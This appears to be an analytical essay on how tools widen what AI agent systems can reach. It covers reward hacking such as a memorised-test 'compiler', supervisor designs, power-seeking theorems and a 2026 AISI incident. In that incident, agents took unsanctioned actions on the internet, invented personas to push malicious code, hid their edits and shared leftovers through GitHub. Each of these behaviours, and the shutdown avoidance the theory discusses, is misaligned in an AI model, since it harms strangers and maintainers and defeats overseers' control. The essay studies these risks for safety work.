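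One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. It gave the same results as a compiler on those inputs but could not compile code, and nobody could have discovered this without trying new inputs. The same could happen when a distilled model replaces a tool.

Incompetence probably explains some of the gap. An agent that builds every feature honestly but can't get them to work together would also have a gap, and weaker models did have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues also measured how agents behave when working towards visible tests, not what training on such tests does to a model. On that question, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit loopholes in their tasks. All the frontier models it covers did so to some extent, with Grok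 4 among the most frequent and Claude models the least.

The trend in reward hacking over time is less clear. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports reward hacking by all three commercial coding agents it tested, even on unambiguous problems. Newer Anthropic reasoning models hacked less than older ones, but they may now hack on harder tasks instead.

The test runner didn't change or acquire an aim in any of these cases. It reported that the tests had passed, whereas a copy of a decent programmer, asked by the same agent to review its compiler, might have objected to the table. A careless human reviewer could also approve the table, so these cases don't show that tools cause reward hacking. But a tool's fixed behaviour makes it easier for training to find a weakness and keep using it, because the same trick works every time.

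### Letting the overseer see what the tools return

Christiano addressed the problem of supervising such a model in a 2022 written discussion, when a critic asked how a supervisor could keep up with a planner that learns things by using a calculator. In his simplified scheme, a single network has two outputs: a planner that proposes actions and a supervisor that answers questions about their effects, such as how turning on a machine will affect a room's temperature. A person uses the supervisor's answers to decide the planner's reward.

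If the planner proposes using the calculator, the supervisor can help the person judge whether this is a good idea before anyone sees the result. A request that looks risky gets a low reward. If the planner goes ahead, both the planner and the supervisor receive the result and can update on it. They also train on the same episodes and share most of their network.

Showing the supervisor what the planner's tools return prevents the planner from gaining an advantage simply because those tools gave it information the supervisor lacks. It would also help with calculator hacking. A user who sees only the final reply can't tell whether the model searched, but a supervisor with the browser's record could see that the model had only done a sum. Similarly, a supervisor that can see the compiler's code as well as the test results might notice 2,900 lines of memorised inputs.

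The planner and the supervisor may draw different conclusions from the same data. Christiano said that his own work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence that the supervisor doesn't mention. He expected training to find the option of reporting the planner's beliefs, and to prefer another option only if it scored better. That could happen if the person marking the answers can't recognise the true one. He said the scheme could also fail if a model earns high rewards for the sake of some long-term aim and acts on that aim once circumstances change.

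A supervisor and planner that share data can also share mistakes. If a web page contains a planted instruction, both read it, and because their outputs come from largely the same network, an attack that works on one may well work on the other. Keeping the page away from the supervisor would protect it, but it would then lack information the planner has. In an earlier essay, Christiano described a related danger, that a model helping to set its own reward might manipulate the reward so that it rewards further manipulation. He suggested having the overseer sometimes work without the model's help, or using an older version of the model.

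The supervisor also can't tell from a solver's output how large a search produced it, so the shared data would have to include a record of the search.

If the model has absorbed the tool, the supervisor has no tool call to judge in advance and no output to read afterwards. The tool's work is now part of the network's internal computation, which the supervisor can use only if training has taught it to. Builders who want Christiano's arrangement to cover their tools therefore have to train the next model on the calls themselves and check after each round that it still makes them. This loses some of the speed that distillation is meant to provide, because the new model has to wait for the tool each time.

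## How goal-free tools widen the outcomes the whole system can reach

A tree can satisfy all five premises and still become more dangerous when it gets a new tool, because it can now do things it couldn't do before. Some of those things will be mistakes, and they may be worse than any mistake it could have made without the tool.

### The containment argument

Each node of a system S chooses which subquestions to ask, which tools to call and what to reply. A complete plan specifies what every node would do, given what it has seen so far. Each plan leads to an outcome, or to a probability distribution over outcomes if chance plays a part. The set of reachable outcomes, R(S), contains every outcome or distribution that some plan leads to.

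Now add a tool T that the nodes may use or ignore. Every plan available in S is still available in S + T, because the nodes can simply never call T. Therefore

R(S) ⊆ R(S + T).

Let u be any way of scoring outcomes. The highest score in a set can't fall when the set gets larger, so

max u over R(S + T) ≥ max u over R(S).

The tool raises the best attainable score or leaves it the same, whatever u measures. For example, u could measure how well the outcome meets the user's real wishes, a badly chosen proxy for them, or a thief's chances of getting away with a robbery. Applying the argument to −u shows that the worst attainable score falls or stays the same.

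The containment holds only if the tool is optional and its presence changes nothing else. A tool whose instructions take up 10 of a node's 15 minutes would break it, because the nodes would no longer have time for some of the old plans. The result also describes what the nodes could do, which may differ from what they will do. Some models lost correct answers when given access to a geochemistry simulator, although they could have ignored it and answered as before.

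A tree with several tools can reach outcomes that no single tool makes possible. A chemical catalogue lets it name a dangerous substance and an order form lets it buy anything it can name, but it needs both to buy a substance it learned about from the catalogue. Ten optional tools allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, so a builder who tests each tool separately leaves most of the possibilities untested.

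The definition lets a node's choices depend only on what it has seen, which matters for tools that supply facts. Suppose a tree gets one attempt to open a safe with a four-digit code, and every code is equally likely. No plan opens the safe with a probability above 1 in 10,000, even though one of the codes the tree could type is correct. If the tree can look up the code first, one plan opens the safe every time, so the lookup adds an outcome the tree can reach even though it does nothing to the safe itself.

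### From 5 to −20

The best attainable result can rise while the actual result gets much worse. Suppose a farmer asks a tree how to reduce beetle damage to a bean crop. The nodes collect options, estimate how much money each would save, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The estimates leave out effects beyond the farm. The farmer then gives the tree access to a database of farm chemicals, which lists an insecticide that works very well on beetles but also kills the bees that pollinate the neighbouring orchards, causing a loss of £28,000.

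| Option | Score | True worth | Needs the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting | 3 | 3 | No |
| Crop rotation | 5 | 5 | No |
| Insecticide | 8 | −20 | Yes |

Adding the database changes the tree's recommendation from crop rotation, which is worth 5, to the insecticide, which is worth −20. The farmer's goal and the tree's method of choosing stay the same. The database has no goal and gave correct information about beetles.

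The tree could still recommend crop rotation, so the best true worth it can reach is 5 in both cases, as the containment argument implies. But anyone who monitored only the score would see it rise from 5 to 8 and record an improvement.

The estimate contained the mistake from the start, but it did no harm while the score matched the true worth of every option the tree could find. The tree's long record of good advice about nets and crop rotation therefore gives the farmer little evidence of how it will perform with the database. Earlier, finding a flaw in an evaluator took a search over many candidates, but here a single new option is enough.

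Whether the farmer should accept such a tool depends on how often it leads to a bad choice and how bad that choice can be. Suppose the database always adds an option that scores 8. With probability p this option is worth −20, and otherwise it is worth 8. The expected result is

8(1 − p) − 20p = 8 − 28p,

which is better than 5 if p is below 3/28, or about 10.7%. If the bad option were worth −2,000 instead, p would have to be below 3/2,008, or about one in 670. A tool that can cause greater harm therefore needs a more accurate score before it is worth adding.

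### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Whether a system will use its extra options is a separate question. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results on the related question of when an agent does best by keeping its options open.

They work with Markov decision processes. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and its action in each state determines the probabilities of the next one. A reward function gives every state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most discounted reward. The power of a state s is

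POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the largest discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. Power thus measures how well the agent could do from s, averaged over the goals it might have.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, all within one step, the power is n/(n + 1).

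By the containment argument, an optional tool can't reduce V* for any reward function, so it never reduces power. The theorems also compare sets of options where neither contains the other.

For example, suppose an agent can go left to state A or right to a junction where it chooses between B and C. It stays in whichever state it reaches, and only the long-run average reward counts. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to A, B and C. A gets the highest reward in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. If A means being switched off and the agent could end up in 1,000 other states, then A is optimal in only one in 1,001 of the equally weighted assignments.

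Turner and colleagues prove a general version. One set of final situations contains a copy of another if some way of swapping states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. When this holds, and a further condition keeps the remaining options separate, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They conclude that policies which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In their version of Pac-Man, the maze and ghosts stay the same but the rewards can be anything. Staying alive is usually optimal because the player can reach thousands of different situations, whereas dying leads only to the "game over" screen.

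An agent may face a similar choice when it must either keep its internet connection or give it up for good. If staying connected lets it reach a copy of every outcome available offline, plus others, then most ways of rearranging its rewards across outcomes favour staying connected.

### Why a given tree may not seek power

"Most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers don't pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Even if 1,000 out of 1,001 arrangements favour staying switched on, a designer could deliberately choose the remaining one.

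The theorems are also about optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Learned policies are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent can't observe all the relevant facts. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to such cases but haven't proved it, and they say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. An HCH tree fits these assumptions even less well. Its nodes try to answer the questions they receive, and the definition of HCH doesn't require the tree as a whole to maximise a reward over future states.

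How far ahead the system looks matters too. When γ is 0, only the next state's reward counts. In Turner and colleagues' main example, more options lie to the right than to the left, but when γ is 0 and the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, both directions are equally likely to be optimal. A node with 15 minutes to answer one question is closer to this case if it cares only about its answer. A tree that runs a company for ten years and considers the later effects of each action is closer to γ = 1.

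An optimal agent sometimes chooses an option that gives it less power. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4, from which it can reach three final situations, or to a state with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of the three. When the rewards are independent random numbers and the agent barely discounts future rewards, the second move is optimal with probability 2/3. The first move is a slower route to the two shared situations, so it is optimal only when the third is the best. Similarly, a node that already knows the answer has no reason to use a search engine.

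The formula also counts actions the agent would never find. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person therefore has the power to win. They suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, there are five final states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows how to reach only the other three has a power of 3/4. If it learns the two hidden actions, its power rises to 5/6. A search engine that found those actions would raise the agent's power by the same amount without changing the environment.

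### Copies widen the set too

Someone defending tools could reply that the containment argument applies equally to agent copies. If nodes can choose whether to call an extra copy, adding that copy can also raise the best attainable score but never lower it. Amplification is meant to let a system do more, so wider reach is hardly a fault specific to tools. It would be fairer to compare a tree with a tool to a tree with enough copies to do the same work.

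A tree of copies could in principle do the work of a code interpreter with no network connection, since copies can carry out any program step by step. If the tree and the interpreter are equally capable, the range of outcomes the system can reach is no reason to prefer the copies, although their ability to refuse might be.

But builders who adopt a tool rarely keep capability the same. With a budget of 1,000 nodes, a tree can do 250 multiplications like 351 × 5,019 at four nodes each, or 1,000 at one node each with a calculator. Most builders would use the calculator to do more multiplications, rather than do the same 250 with a quarter of the nodes. A tree of copies that needed 28 years to run a program would miss almost any deadline, so the tree with the interpreter can reach more outcomes with the same resources.

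For tools that act on the outside world, the builder also has to consider who gets access. A tree whose copies can only answer questions can't pay an invoice, however many copies it has. If the builder gave one copy the login to a bank account, that tree could make payments just as a tree with a payment tool could, and in both trees the wider reach would come from the login. Replacing a copy that has no login with a payment tool both swaps a copy for a tool and gives the tree access to the account, and the argument that tools add no new goal covers only the swap.

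This kind of replacement also falls outside the containment argument, which covers only adding a tool while keeping everything else. A copy that can telephone the bank might persuade a clerk to make an exception, while a payment program might pay 1,000 invoices in a minute. Neither tree's reachable set contains the other's, so one has to compare the specific things each tree could do.

### When the tool only returns information

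Ought assumed in its basic schemes that a tree affects the world only through its final response. This remains true when the tree has only functional tools, since it can't use them to delete a file or send an email. Such a tree is easier to supervise because somebody can read its answer before it has any effect.

However, people act on answers. The chemical database in the farm example was a functional tool, but the bees still died because the farmer followed the tree's advice. A farmer who knew about the bees would have rejected the advice. But people mostly ask for advice about things they don't know well, so the person reading the answer may be the least able to spot what is wrong with it.

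Restricting the format of the answer limits the outcomes more reliably. If the tree can only reply "netting" or "rotation", it can't recommend an insecticide, whatever database it uses. Facts from the database could still change which of the two it picks, and so make the result better or worse. The restriction also prevents the tree from recommending a better method. A 500-word free-text answer could include one, but it could also include instructions for doing a great deal of damage.

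It can also be hard to provide a tool that only fetches information. A search engine's operator receives every query, so a node that pastes a client's letter into the search box has sent the letter to another company. An ordinary internet connection can usually upload programs as well as download them. Builders who want a tree to be able only to read have to block everything else the connection can do.

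### A checker that every output must pass

Some tools shrink the set of reachable outcomes. Suppose a system may release an output only if a checker accepts it, and let V be the set of outcomes that can follow from accepted outputs. If the final output is the system's only effect on the world, the reachable outcomes are R(S) ∩ V, plus the outcome in which the system releases nothing. Leaving aside that extra outcome, for every goal the best attainable score cannot rise and the worst cannot fall.

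The same proof checker can widen or narrow the set of outcomes the system can reach, depending on how the builder connects it. If nodes may consult it whenever they like, it is an optional tool and the containment argument applies. If every output has to pass it, the set shrinks.

For example, suppose a tree writes control software for lifts and has to submit each program with a formal proof that the doors never open between floors. A correct checker rejects every program without a valid proof, however persuasive the tree's explanation is and however many programs it searched through. It also rejects safe programs that the tree couldn't prove safe. But it will accept a program that leaves people stuck for an hour, because the proof only has to cover the doors. The proof also relies on a description of the lift, so a worn sensor missing from that description could still let the doors open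 between floors.

A builder can add a tool and a compulsory checker together. Suppose the chemical database also lists a supplier of parasitic wasps that attack the beetles, an option that scores 7 and is worth 7. A checker that blocks any product known to harm bees would remove the insecticide, and the tree would recommend the wasps. The outcome would be worth 7, compared with 5 without the database and −20 with the database but no checker. The checker needs only a list of products that harm bees, so it can also be a goal-free tool.

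The checker has to cover every way the system can affect the world. If a code interpreter has an open network connection, a program can send an email before the tree finishes its answer, and checking the final answer is then too late to stop it. A firewall that limits where programs can connect is another kind of compulsory checker. Some cyber tests in the summer of 2026 showed what can happen without one.

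### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, compared two simulated computer networks for measuring hacking ability. It set seven models a challenge on these networks, such as finding a protected piece of data, and gave them open internet access so they could download the programs they needed, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted on the live internet without permission 19 times, in 10 of the 122 runs.

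| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down the runs within an hour.

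The agents' goal was to solve the challenge, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The internet connection had no goal of its own. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), internet access "enabled their actions on the open internet in this setting". Willison was not at all surprised that the agents attacked real targets, given that AISI had left the network open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

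Besides the connection, a faulty prompt contributed in several runs by leading the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the intended task. But some agents went outside it even when they had everything they needed. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how they could and couldn't use the open internet. The testers therefore understood AISI's intended boundary better than the agents did.

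The table doesn't give a reliable rate for each model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol likewise used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. In effect, agents that were supposed to be working separately shared a memory through GitHub. AISI also traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

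### What a comparison without internet access would show

AISI's account of the incident includes no runs without internet access, so we can't tell from the figures how much the connection changed the agents' behaviour. We know from the containment argument that without a connection or a breakout, the agents would have taken no actions on the live internet. It would be more useful to know whether they would have broken the rules just as often inside the simulated network. If so, the connection changed only where the rule-breaking could do damage. If they would have broken the rules less often, the connection also gave them a reason or an opportunity to do so.

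To find out, testers could randomly assign runs of each model to two groups with the same tasks and prompts, and give only one group internet access. They would need to count all out-of-scope actions in both groups, including those on the test machine. They should also prevent agents in the connected group from finding anything other runs left behind, or the runs would again influence one another. The connection could lead to a convincing imitation of the internet, so that no real person was at risk.

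Other tests suggest that agents look for shortcuts wherever they can. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined in cyber tests sometimes went outside the task or broke its rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked the machine they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer. An automated monitor counted these cases and may have missed some. More capable models didn't attempt this more often, which AISI attributes partly to differences in how developers train them. In one task that was impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, but failed because they were secure.

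An accident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, is the closest thing to the missing comparison. Its testers believed the models had no internet access and told them so, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target's name happened to match a real website's address. The model attacked the website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, then found login details and used them to operate the site.

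In this case the model was doing what its prompt asked. If the connection had been closed, it would have attacked the same name, but the attack would have hit a simulated machine or nothing at all. The wider reach was enough to turn an ordinary test into an attack on a stranger, with no change in the model's aim and perhaps none in its behaviour. This is only one incident, and OpenAI doesn't say how many runs had the same fault, so we can't estimate a rate from it.

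Simulations let researchers study what models try to do without letting them affect real systems. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. This comparison is between different models, not between the same model with and without access.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened the controls on internet access, started monitoring each run in real time, and reconsidered its test design. AISI doesn't train the models, so it changed what they could reach. In its earlier report, AISI said that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

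Restricting a connection doesn't have to mean removing it. Suppose agents can only download programs from a fixed collection that the testers have copied and checked. Let T be the open connection and T′ this restricted version. If everything an agent can do with T′ is also possible with T, then

R(S) ⊆ R(S + T′) ⊆ R(S + T).

With T′, an agent can still get the programs it needs for the challenge, but it can't write to a maintainer or leave messages for other agents. It also can't get a program that the testers forgot to include, so it may fail at a challenge that a human attacker with an ordinary connection would solve.
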